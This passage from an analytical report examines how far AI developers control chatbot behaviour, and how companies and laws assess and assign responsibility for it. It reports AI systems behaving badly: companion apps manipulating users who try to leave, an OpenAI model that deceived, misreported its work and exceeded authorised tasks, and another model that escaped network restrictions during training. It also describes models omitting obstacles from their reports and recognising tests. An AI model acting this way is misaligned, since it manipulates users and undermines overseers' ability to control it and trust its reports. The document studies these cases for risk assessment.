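A developer's written rules can allow chatbot conduct that looks like a loss of control. Global News carried a Reuters investigation of August 2025 into an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which covered Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The document permitted chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. It also allowed them to make false medical claims and to help someone argue that Black people are "dumber than white people". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document.

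Meta's document told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots, according to the Reuters passage quoted by Willison (2025). Because it permitted flirtation without requiring it, the result could easily look accidental. A model pretrained on many love stories can flirt without further instruction. If the rules call a flirtatious reply to a child acceptable, a contractor reviewing it has no reason to mark it down, and training will not discourage it. The behaviour would then persist because of Meta's rules, even though nobody at the company had to write a romantic line.

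An outsider with only the chats could not have told whether Meta had permitted this behavior or a safeguard had failed. The leaked rules show what Meta permitted, but not how often its chatbots behaved this way or how consistently contractors applied the document.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. It called their inclusion an error, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office. The office objected that the document repeatedly gave examples of chatbots talking with children, which makes a single slip less likely, although reviewers could have missed a sentence in more than 200 pages. Meta could change the rule in days because it controlled the text directly. Changing what its trained models wrote could have taken longer.

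#### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

The evidence about intent is less clear in the study by De Freitas and colleagues, which examined what companion apps write when a user tries to leave. The researchers tested six apps and collected 200 replies from each. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion before the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two researchers then judged whether each reply used one of six manipulative tactics.

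| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, a wellness app the researchers used as a contrast. With Flourish, the average is 31.2%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too early, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others pressed the user with questions or hinted at something the user would miss. In 13%, the character refused to let the user go, for example by grabbing the user's arm.

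The two coders agreed almost perfectly, but they had also written the categories and expected Flourish to behave better. The researchers picked popular characters at random for PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai. Members of the public write characters on Character.ai, so the company's model may not be responsible for every clingy reply to a goodbye there. A simulated user who leaves after four exchanges also differs from someone who has talked to the same companion for months.

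De Freitas and colleagues think that Flourish's result shows manipulation is not inevitable. None of its 200 replies were manipulative, so its true rate of manipulation is probably below 1.5%, and a companion app can clearly let users say goodbye without manipulating them. But Flourish sells wellness support, and a company whose characters play jealous lovers could object that the 
same behaviour would make them less convincing. That objection would be about what customers want, not about whether the company can prevent manipulation.

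The study does not establish that anyone designed the replies to keep users talking. The researchers leave open whether the replies came from optimising the models, from developers' instructions or from side effects of fine-tuning, and whether designers knew how common they were. A model trained on fiction might well write a reluctant farewell when playing a devoted partner, even if nobody designed it to.

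Further experiments suggest why a company might keep such replies. Each of 1,161 adults talked with the researchers' own chatbot for 15 minutes, chose a goodbye message and received one of six prepared answers. After a neutral answer, participants sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot said it wanted to add one more thing, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity helped explain the difference, but enjoyment did not. Participants were told to say goodbye, so they may have had less reason to leave than someone going to bed.

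In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 46 for a neutral goodbye, 43 when the character promised one more thing, and 74 when it grabbed the user's arm. If those intentions match what people do, a company that compared versions of its chatbot by time spent and subscriptions cancelled would drop the grabbing and keep the promise. It could end up with a manipulative product without anyone there intending to manipulate users, but it would still have chosen to judge the versions by those two measures.

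The companies named in the study have had a warning since it appeared in August 2025. They can count such replies in their own logs and instruct their characters to accept a goodbye. If someone repeated the audit now and found that an app's rate had barely changed, and its owner had tried nothing, the owner would more likely be unwilling than unable to lower it.

### Withholding a model

OpenAI, by contrast, shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 after internal tests. It had planned to release the model in October for use in ChatGPT and its programming product Codex. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for.

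OpenAI also disclosed a benefit it was giving up, as Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "laziness", the tendency of models to give up when a task gets hard. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that did not take unsafe or unauthorised actions. This is unusually direct evidence of a company weighing an alternative. But neither report gives test scores, so outsiders cannot tell what standard OpenAI had set or how far the model fell short of it.

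The episode also illustrates that a developer cannot count on one version's good behaviour carrying over to the next. OpenAI had tested whether models would go beyond an authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, in none. That result is open to dispute, because Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ranked the two models in the opposite order, finding GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

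Developers directly control whether they release a model. OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra from ChatGPT's users, which did not require knowing why the model misreported its work or how to train it to stop. But the decision depended on tests that revealed the problem. OpenAI had released the GPT-4o update that flattered users because its tests had not detected the flattery.

Withholding a model from customers also does little to control what it does inside the company. On 20 September, for example, a different OpenAI model that was supposed to work offline got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

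The pause in releases was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before its rival Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, has a section on "blocker deception". In passages quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work and showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested.

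OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of inaccurate reporting, and the new version still had a form of that fault. It may have been a large improvement on the shelved model, since the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra instead. The delay gave OpenAI about seven weeks to work on the problem and decide how much of it to accept.

OpenAI held back a finished product while competing closely with Anthropic, which weakens any general claim that competition leaves developers no choice. But OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and was under scrutiny after several security incidents. Business customers also have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions and hides having done so. A company deciding whether to withhold an affectionate AI companion would face different pressure, because its customers might want the behaviour that worried its testers.

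### Building on another company's model

Many companies that sell chatbots could not have made OpenAI's decision, because they rent their models. For example, a hypothetical firm with ten employees sells a companion chatbot called Nora. The firm writes the system prompt, stores the chatbot's memories, designs its face, filters its messages and decides who may use it. Some suppliers also let customers fine-tune a model with their own examples. The firm can switch suppliers or stop selling Nora.

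A company that builds on another developer's model normally cannot see the pretraining text, the rewards used in post-training or the model's internal activity. If its chatbot, Nora, becomes possessive, the company can remove lines from its prompt one at a time and see whether the behaviour stops. If the behaviour continues with an empty prompt, the cause is probably in the model, and the company can only write a counter-instruction, filter the replies or complain to the supplier.

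Complaints may achieve little. Fifteen of the developers Lee and colleagues interviewed described limited ownership of risks, either because other teams had built the components or because the developers considered the risks someone else's responsibility. One IBM developer's agent depended on a tool with a security flaw, but fixing it was "not a priority" for the IBM team that owned the tool, so the developer's team had to look for a workaround. The study contains little about outside suppliers, but a firm with ten employees would presumably have even less influence over a company that serves millions.

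#### When the supplier changes or retires the model

Suppliers often offer a model under a general name that always points to the latest version, and under dated names that each point to a fixed version. If Nora's firm uses the general name, her character can change overnight even though nobody at the firm changed anything. A dated version prevents this until the supplier retires it, and the firm has to switch to another version by the supplier's deadline.

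Before moving to a new model, the firm can compare the old and new versions, but detecting changes in rare behaviours takes large tests. Suppose Nora discourages users from seeing their friends in 1% of conversations with the old model and 2% with the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the firm would need about 2,300 test conversations with each version. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.2%, it would need about 23,500 with each. Software can simulate the users and label the replies, so the main obstacles are money and time. If a firm tests only 50 conversations and finds nothing wrong, that result partly reflects how much it chose to spend on testing.

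The firm cannot get its old model back, however thorough its comparison. It can rewrite the prompt until the new Nora sounds similar, but users who have talked to her every day may notice differences that no test measured, and they will probably blame the firm. The firm should tell them beforehand that it depends on a supplier, and it can ask for a long notice period when it signs the contract. If a workable alternative was available, choosing a supplier that promises neither notice nor fixed versions is itself a design choice.

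#### When the supplier releases the model openly

Some developers publish a model's weights, the values set during training, so that anyone can download and run the model. This lets Nora's firm avoid forced updates, because it can keep the same version for as long as it can pay for the computers. The firm can also inspect the model's internal activity and retrain it, as Cheng and colleagues did when they made a small open model sound less human in about three hours. If the firm substantially changes the model, it becomes a developer itself and has to check whether its training has caused side effects.

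The original developer gives up much of its control in exchange. OpenAI could retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT because it ran the model on its own service, but the publisher of an open model cannot withdraw copies that others have downloaded. Customers can also train away the model's safeguards or remove its system prompt. If the publisher finds a fault, it can release a corrected version, but Nora's firm may keep the old one because its users like her as she is.

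## How to assess impacts when control is partial

The firm that sells Nora, the hypothetical AI companion that runs on another company's model, has to assess it without fully knowing why it writes what it does, and the model's supplier may not know either. The firm can still produce a useful assessment if it separates its decisions from its expectations and states how strong the evidence is for each expectation. Published standards require some of these steps.

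### What the standards require

Four documents show how much the requirements differ. ISO/IEC 42005, which two international standards bodies published in May 2025, is voluntary guidance for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act legally requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* is a method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the OECD notes that it is not legally binding. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) is a form the company wrote for its own product teams.

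| Document | Intended use | Foreseeable misuse | Alternatives | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Describe intended and unintended uses | Assess the impact of misuse and of system failure | No separate heading | Consider reassessment when the system, its use or its context changes |
| Article 27 | Describe how the deployer will use the system for its intended purpose | Not listed, though the deployer must consider the provider's information about risks | Not listed | Update when the deployer considers that something has changed |
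| HUDERIA | Map the system's context, design and deployment | No separate stage, but the analysis of risk factors can include it | Decide early whether AI is an appropriate solution | Repeat as the system or its surroundings change |
| Microsoft's template | List each intended use, with its benefits and harms | Describe how misuse could harm each group | Explain how the system solves the problem, recognising that other solutions may exist | At least yearly, for new uses and before each release stage, under a separate company standard |

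None of the four clearly requires a company to compare versions of the same product. HUDERIA comes closest. According to DataGuidance, a legal research service, its first stage includes deciding whether an AI system is an appropriate solution. But a company that has already decided to sell a companion also needs to compare Nora with a less affectionate version. The contents list in Standards Australia's *Information technology* (2025), which adopts the ISO/IEC text unchanged, has a heading for measures to address harms but none for rejected designs.

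All four documents also rely on predictions about behaviour. The final draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the developer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". This definition concerns what users do, but with a companion, the model's behaviour is often harder to predict. Suppose a lonely man tells Nora that nobody else listens to him, and she replies that she is all he needs. This is not misuse, because he used the product as intended, and the firm might not record it as a failure, because the software ran normally. The assessor can cover such cases by defining failure by its effect on the user.

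An assessment under Article 27 relies on the provider's predictions. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists six things a deployer must describe, including who is likely to be affected and the specific risks to them, taking into account information from the system's provider. If the provider has not discovered a behaviour, the deployer may have no reason to look for it. In the system failure section of Microsoft's template, teams define "predictable failures", which leaves out failures that nobody predicted.

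HUDERIA depends less on an initial forecast because it requires regular review. But the contents list published by the Council of Europe places triage, the decision about how much further assessment a system needs, before consulting affected people and assessing impacts in detail. A firm that describes Nora as light entertainment might stop at triage, before testing what she says to people in distress.

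A 2026 EU amendment contains a more useful idea of foreseeability, although it deals with images. It bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the ban can apply even if nobody intended that use (Council of the EU, 2026). The ban covers systems that lack adequate safeguards and whose design or training makes such images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A tester can check whether an outcome is reproducible by repeating the same prompts. Nora's assessor could do the same with possessive replies, without deciding whether the user misused the product.

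Few companies that sell AI companions have to follow any of these documents. Article 27 of the EU AI Act mainly covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The EU has postponed the duties for such high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. *AI Omnibus*, an analysis by the European civil-society law group ECNL, criticises the delay. China, by contrast, requires security assessments of some human-like AI services.

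The final draft's wording on review is also weaker than it may appear. It says that organisations "should consider" reassessment after certain changes, whereas CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a law firm's guide to the standard, describes it as "required". The draft also recommends reassessing before making the change. Nora's firm cannot do that if its supplier replaces the model without warning, so it needs a fixed model version or advance notice.

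### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He advised choosing options that people can correct cheaply if they turn out to be mistaken, and looking for mistakes early, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he did not expect to solve the problem.

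Developers face the same problem with model releases. Before pretraining, a developer can change anything about a model but has no model to test. After training, it can test the model, but changing the pretraining text would mean starting again. After release, it can see how millions of people use the model, but by then some have become attached to it and other companies have built on it. If the developer has published the weights, it can no longer withdraw the model.

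The dilemma is more severe for some choices than for others. Developers know some things early on. For example, a firm that launches a romantic companion in 2026 can read what happened when Replika withdrew erotic role-play in 2023. Some late changes are also easy, as when OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day. An assessor with limited time should therefore focus before launch on the decisions that will be hardest to reverse, such as offering romance, and can leave the wording of a menu until later.

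In a staged release, a company first gives a new version to a small share of users, so that it can learn more before the release becomes hard to reverse. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and sends 1% of them to a new model. A behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would appear about ten times on the first day. A laboratory test of 3,000 conversations would have a 74% chance of missing it. But somebody has to detect those ten cases, and the people in those conversations bear the risk. A two-week trial would also reveal little about dependence that takes months to develop.

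Frequent releases do not remove the dilemma either. A company can correct a fault in its next version, but what it has learned about the old model may not apply to the new one. Governments face a similar problem when they regulate AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

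### Assessing a companion chatbot

Suppose a firm is preparing to launch Nora, a chatbot for adults that will remember earlier chats, send notifications and offer a romantic mode. The firm expects a million conversations a month. An assessment should start with the decisions that are still open, because the firm can act on those.

#### Choices and degrees of control

For each choice, the firm records at least one workable alternative and answers the four questions about control.

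| Choice | Alternative | Set | Predict | Verify | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a romantic mode | Launch without it | The option yes, the replies partly | Partly | By testing samples | The option yes, users' attachment no |
| Remember earlier chats | Save only what the user approves | Storage yes, what a model's summaries say partly | Partly | By reading stored entries | Yes, if deletion works |
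| Send notifications | Leave them off by default | Yes | Partly | By comparing users with and without them | Yes, though habits may remain |
| Tell Nora to accept goodbyes | Give no instruction | The text yes, her replies partly | Partly | By testing samples | Yes |
| Let the model answer messages about self-harm | Send text written by staff | The text yes, detection of such messages partly | Partly | By testing samples | Future replies yes, harm already done no |
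| Use the supplier's latest model | Use a fixed version | Yes, until the supplier retires it | Partly | By comparing versions | Only while the old version is available |

The answer for "Predict" is the same in every row because even a fully controlled feature affects people whom the firm does not control. The answers about reversal differ more, and they show where mistakes would do the most harm.

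The firm should also record why it rejected each alternative. "We kept notifications on because we expect them to raise subscriptions" is uncomfortable to write, but a later reader can evaluate it. The entry for memory needs its own test, since a chatbot's statement that it has forgotten something may be false. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends checking that deletion removes the information rather than temporarily suppressing it.

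#### From features to possible harms

The firm next has to work out how each choice could hurt someone. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) describes one pathway, in which a human-like system leads users to form an emotional connection with it. They may then rely on it too much, which can threaten their privacy and autonomy. A man might come to see Nora as a confidante, tell her about his sister's illness and later let her talk him out of visiting his sister. The disclosure affects his sister's privacy as well as his own.

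The firm can test each step in the pathway, and some may turn out to be false. Akbulut and colleagues themselves say the effects of human-like AI are often benign. In the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, more human-like chatbots did not gain more trust during a short chat. An assessor who assumes that human-likeness always creates trust could spend the budget on the wrong risk.

DECAI (Design-Enhanced Control of AI systems) is a method for turning features into testable predictions. Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024) developed it in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* after reviewing 27 papers on harmful interface designs. Only about a quarter of those papers addressed long-term effects, and only briefly.

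The method borrows from control theory, the study of systems that adjust themselves through feedback. In a heating system, a thermostat reads the temperature of a room and turns the heating up or down, which changes the next reading. In DECAI, the AI takes the place of the thermostat and the user takes the place of the room. The interface connects the two by presenting the AI's output and collecting the user's response:

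O(t + 1) = f(O(t), α × I(t))

O(t) is the AI's output at time t, and I(t) is the user's input as the interface records it. The function f produces the next output, and α sets how strongly the user's input affects that output. In Nora's case, memory would probably raise α, because something a user says once can then influence many later sessions.

Ibrahim and colleagues also classify how strongly a feature pushes a user towards an action, from refusing it, through allowing and encouraging it, to demanding it. An assessor then works through five stages. Applied to a notification that says "I miss you", they might go as follows:

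1. The user's condition: he is lonely and awake at midnight.
2. The feature and its push: the notification encourages him to return.
3. The effect: he talks to Nora when he would otherwise have slept.
4. Change over time: he may start ignoring the messages, or come to feel that he has to answer them.
5. The frequency of updates: Nora's memory changes after every session, so each late night can affect the next.

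The firm could test the third and fourth predictions by turning notifications off for a random half of consenting users and comparing the two groups' late-night use over several weeks.

DECAI helps an assessor decide what to test but does not supply the results. Its two worked examples, on video recommendations and medical advice from a chatbot, end in hypotheses that Ibrahim and colleagues did not test. The model also includes only one user and one AI, so an assessor has to add the sister separately. In the model, the goal of the whole loop is to minimise harm to the user, but a company may have tuned its product to raise subscriptions, so the assessor should write down what the company has in fact tuned it for.

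#### Testing realistic conversations

Tests should use the complete product, including Nora's prompt, memory and filters and the exact model version customers will get, because any of these can change her replies. Many behaviours appear only after the first reply, so the simulated conversations need to be long, and some should continue across several sessions with her memory intact.

The firm should decide beforehand what counts as a failure, then test how the system responds to ordinary users as well as to people in distress, people who want romance and people trying to leave. If software labels the replies, people should read a random sample of those labelled harmless as well as those labelled harmful, to estimate how many failures the software misses.

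Even careful tests may not predict real behaviour. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results from pre-release tests do not reliably indicate how useful or risky a system will be in practice. They report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Nora, for example, might behave better with simulated users than with real ones.

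The firm can partly check for this problem. After a small trial with real users, it can, with their permission, mix their conversations with simulated ones and have people guess which are which. If people guess correctly most of the time, the model may also be able to tell, and the simulations need more work. If they do no better than chance, that is encouraging, but the model might still notice clues that people miss.

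#### What a clean test result means

Suppose the firm runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no serious failures. If each conversation fails with probability p, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The result is therefore compatible with a failure rate anywhere from zero to about 0.1%, or up to about 10,000 failures in 10 million conversations. To lower that upper bound to 100 failures, the firm would need about 300,000 tests without a failure.

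The upper bound rises if the tests are not independent. Suppose the 3,000 conversations come from only 30 simulated users, with 100 conversations each, and results from the same user have a correlation of 0.05. Statisticians would then divide the number of tests by 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, which leaves the equivalent of about 500 independent conversations. The bound rises to roughly 0.6%, or 60,000 failures in 10 million conversations. If the conversations are independent but the labelling software misses one failure in five, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

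An overall bound can also hide a high failure rate in a small group. If only 30 of the 3,000 test conversations involve someone in crisis, and the test finds no failures among those 30, the failure rate for such users could still be almost 10%. The firm should therefore test many more crisis conversations than their share of real use would suggest, and report the result separately.

If Nora behaves differently with real users, the true rate can exceed any of these bounds, however many tests the firm runs.

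#### Expected harm

To compare risks, the firm needs to know how many people encounter a behaviour and how badly it affects them, as well as how often it occurs. A simple formula combines these:

expected harm = Σ (probability × exposure × severity), added up over all behaviours

Probability is the chance that the behaviour occurs in a relevant conversation. Exposure is the number of such conversations in a given period, and severity is the average harm when the behaviour occurs. The figures in the table are invented and cover one month. One point of severity represents an evening of distress.

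| Behaviour | Probability | Relevant conversations | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to have feelings or a body | 20% | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 2,000 |
| Pressures a user who says goodbye | 5% | 600,000 | 0.1 | 3,000 |
| Discourages a lonely user from seeing friends | 1% | 100,000 | 5 | 5,000 |
| Encourages self-harm in a crisis | 0 to 1% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 to 20,000 |

The last row gives a range because the firm has run 300 crisis tests and found no failures, which puts an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. The total is therefore between 10,000 and 30,000 points, and all the uncertainty comes from the rarest behaviour. A single total would hide this, so the assessment should give the range.

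Severity is the least objective term. Nobody can establish by measurement that encouraging self-harm is 10,000 times as bad as pressuring someone who says goodbye. The firm can ask clinicians and users to set the weights, and check whether its decision changes under different ones. It should count people as well as conversations. 10,000 possessive replies could reach 10,000 users once each or 200 users fifty times each, and the second may do much more damage to each person.

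Training and system prompts mainly change probability. Age limits, advertising and notifications change exposure by affecting who uses Nora and how often. Access to human help can reduce severity. Some choices change all three. For example, a warmer Nora might make more claims of feeling, attract more lonely users and hurt them more when something goes wrong. If each rose by 20%, expected harm would rise by about 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73). An assessor who looked only at Nora's replies would notice only the 20% rise in probability.

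#### Comparing designs

The firm can now compare two changes to Nora. The first is to instruct the model to accept goodbyes. If this cuts the rate of pressure from 5% to 1%, expected harm falls by 2,400 points a month. The second is to detect messages about self-harm and answer them with text written by staff, as Replika has done. If the detector catches 90% of such conversations, the model composes its own replies in 200 of the 2,000, and expected harm falls by up to 18,000 points.

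The benefit of the second change depends on an unknown failure rate, but the firm doesn't need to know the exact rate to choose between the two. The staff-written text prevents more harm than the goodbye instruction if the failure rate in crisis conversations is above about 0.13%. The firm would need roughly 2,250 crisis tests without a failure to show that the rate is below that, and it has run 300. If it can make only one change before launch, it has good reason to choose the staff-written text, though it can probably make both.

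Comparing two versions of a system is often more reliable than estimating one version's true failure rate, as in Rhodes and Singer's tests of written rules. If the labelling software is too strict, it may be equally strict with both versions.

The formula leaves out benefits. A version of Nora without memory might do less harm but be useless to someone who values being remembered. ISO/IEC 42005 covers benefits as well as harms. The firm should report the two separately, because subtracting harms from benefits would let many users' mild enjoyment cancel out one user's serious injury.

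#### Triggers for rollback and reassessment

The assessment should state in advance which results would make the firm withdraw a change, because after launch the firm will have sales and attached users to protect. For moderately harmful behaviours, the firm can monitor how often they occur. Suppose it checks 5,000 random conversations a week and expects about five in which Nora discourages a user from seeing friends. It could decide to investigate within a day whenever it finds 12 or more, and to roll back the change if it confirms the rise. Chance alone would produce a false alarm about once every three and a half years. If the true rate tripled, the firm would have an 82% chance of finding at least 12 in the first week.

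One confirmed case of the model encouraging self-harm should be enough for the firm to stop it from answering the kind of message that led to it until the firm understands what happened. The firm must also be able to do what it promises. It can roll back to the old model only if that model is still available, and withdrawing a romantic mode may require notice and support for users who depend on it.

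A new model version, a change to the prompt or memory, a new group of users, or a new use that customers have discovered should also lead to a new assessment, even if no measured rate has changed. The Grok incident is a reason to include small prompt changes. For each event, the assessment should name who has the authority to stop the product, since staff who only write reports cannot withdraw a popular feature.

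### Who defines the impacts

An assessor could follow all these steps and still measure the wrong things. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues distinguish the harms that people experience from the "impacts" that an assessment measures. Impacts are stand-ins for harms, and if the company chooses them, it may favour those that it can measure easily or already performs well on.

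Nora's firm might count explicit encouragement of self-harm but not users who gradually stop seeing their families. Its assessment could then be accurate and still miss the harm that most concerns those families. How a firm defines harm can determine what its assessment finds. Meta's leaked content rules, for example, classed some romantic conversation with children as acceptable, so an assessment that counted violations of those rules would have missed those conversations.

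One reply is that every measurement requires somebody to choose what to measure, so having to choose is not a reason to abandon assessment. The firm can reduce the problem by consulting users, relatives and clinicians before it settles the list of impacts, and by publishing the list with the results. HUDERIA has a separate stage for consulting the people affected. But the firm still makes the decision, so the people it consults may not influence it. Metcalf and colleagues would probably want those people to be able to challenge the list as well.

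*An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) argues that any legal duty to carry out an assessment depends partly on the company's good faith, because only the company that builds a system has much of the information needed to assess it. A company that fears lawsuits or lost sales may test narrowly, describe risks vaguely or interpret its duties in whatever way suits it. It could also skew the formula for expected harm in several ways. For example, it could halve the total by choosing lower severity weights, and an outsider might not notice.

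Selbst nevertheless defends assessments, which he says have two aims: to make companies consider harms early, and to create records that regulators and others can learn from. He expects companies' incentives to make the first hard to achieve fully in the short term, but argues that the second doesn't require full compliance. Even an evasive assessment may show which tests a company ran and which it left out.

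Evidence from practice supports both his worry and his defence. Companies publish some unfavourable findings, as OpenAI did about the sycophantic GPT-4o and about GPT-6.2 Astra. But OpenAI described its testers' doubts about GPT-4o only after the release had gone wrong, and Meta's rules became public through a leak.

A New York City law provides a test of a legal duty to publish, although only for bias audits of hiring software. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to post the results of an independent audit. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, examined 391 employers and found posted audits from only 18. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because it lets employers judge whether their tools are covered. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a company was exempt or hiding something.

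A law can leave companies less discretion by basing its coverage on facts that outsiders can check, such as the number of users. It can also require companies to send their assessments to a regulator, as Article 27 does for the deployers it covers. Outside testing would help more, because a regulator that could run its own 3,000 conversations with Nora would not have to rely on the firm's figure for her failure rate. It would still need the firm's records to find out which safer designs the firm had considered and rejected.

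## Legal responsibility for behaviour the developer did not choose

If a regulator found that Nora, the hypothetical AI companion, tells some lonely users to stop seeing their friends, the firm that makes it could truthfully say that nobody there wrote or wanted those messages. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether this excuses anyone, and lawmakers have begun to settle the question in different ways.

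### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can do things for which no person is responsible. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they control it, which means that they know enough to predict its behaviour and could make it behave differently.
2. A learning machine acts on rules that it has acquired from data or experience, so its makers cannot fully predict or control it.
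3. The people who use the machine cannot do so either.
4. For some of what the machine does, therefore, nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

Matthias's claim that makers lose control mainly concerned machines that keep learning in use. It also fits chatbots, though for a somewhat different reason. A chatbot's model usually stays the same between releases, but its developer still cannot predict a particular reply. The developer can often estimate how frequently a kind of reply occurs, which gives some ability to predict the chatbot's behaviour, but less than Matthias required.

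His claim that responsibility requires control is harder to defend. A drunk driver may have no control over the car when it hits someone, but he is still responsible because he was in control when he decided to drink and drive. Philosophers call this tracing. A developer likewise decides what to train on, what to test and whether to release, knowing that the model will sometimes behave unexpectedly. OpenAI did not choose the flattery in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but it decided to release the update after some of its testers said the model felt off. On this view, Nora's firm is responsible for exposing people to the risk of her sentences, even though it did not write them.

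Tracing works only if the person could have foreseen roughly what might go wrong. Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code made models toxic in unrelated conversations. A developer who did such training in good faith before that finding deserves little blame for the result, but one who does it now without testing for such effects deserves more. Developers could always foresee surprises of some kind, which is a good reason for broad tests, gradual releases and a way to roll back. But that expectation is too general to make them blameworthy for every harm that follows. Some gap in blame therefore remains, though it is much smaller than Matthias's argument implies and shrinks as researchers publish their findings.

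The law can also make a company pay for harm without proof that it was to blame. In many legal systems, the keeper of a tiger has to compensate anyone it injures, even if the cage was sound, because the keeper chose to have a tiger. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish blame from the duty to explain what happened, and a company can compensate the people it harmed without fulfilling that duty.

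### New York's ban on certain outputs

New York has imposed legal duties that depend directly on what a chatbot writes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed bill S9051B on 28 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers almost any generative chatbot that holds a conversation, including ChatGPT as well as companion chatbots. It bars operators, the businesses that provide chatbots to users, from giving minors twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features", which the table groups by subject.

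| What the feature does | How far an operator controls it |
|---|---|
| Suggests that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions, or deceives minors about its being a non-sentient machine | Partly, through training, prompts and filters |
| Implies a personal or professional relationship or a position of authority, or presents personal opinions or emotional appeals | Partly, and ordinary phrases such as "I think" may count |
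| Flatters the user | Partly, and the law does not define flattery or sycophancy |
| Raises the user's emotions without being asked | Partly |
| Uses personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before | Directly, if the software deletes everything the user said; partly, if a model chooses what to keep |
| Promotes self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, encourages secrecy or isolation, or produces sexual material | Partly, though software can replace some replies with text written by staff |
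| Puts engagement above the chatbot's safeguards | Directly over the reward used in training, partly over its effects |
| Simulates companionship in other ways that the attorney general specifies | Depends on the rule |

A feature is unsafe if it produces such output "at any point" in an interaction, and no developer of a generative chatbot can be sure of meeting that standard. Suppose an assistant sends a million replies a month to minors in New York, and its developer has reduced claims to have feelings to one reply in 100,000. The assistant would still make about ten such claims a month. The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation, so if a court counted each reply separately, the maximum penalty would be about $250,000 a month.

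An operator might argue that one stray sentence is not a "design feature". If courts agree, the law will apply to a chatbot's tendencies, which a developer can measure and reduce. If they disagree, operators can be certain of complying only if they keep minors away from generative chatbots or show minors only replies that staff have written. Even the exemptions require more control than developers have. A research or technical assistant is exempt only if it is "unable to respond" on other topics, and a system prompt cannot guarantee that.

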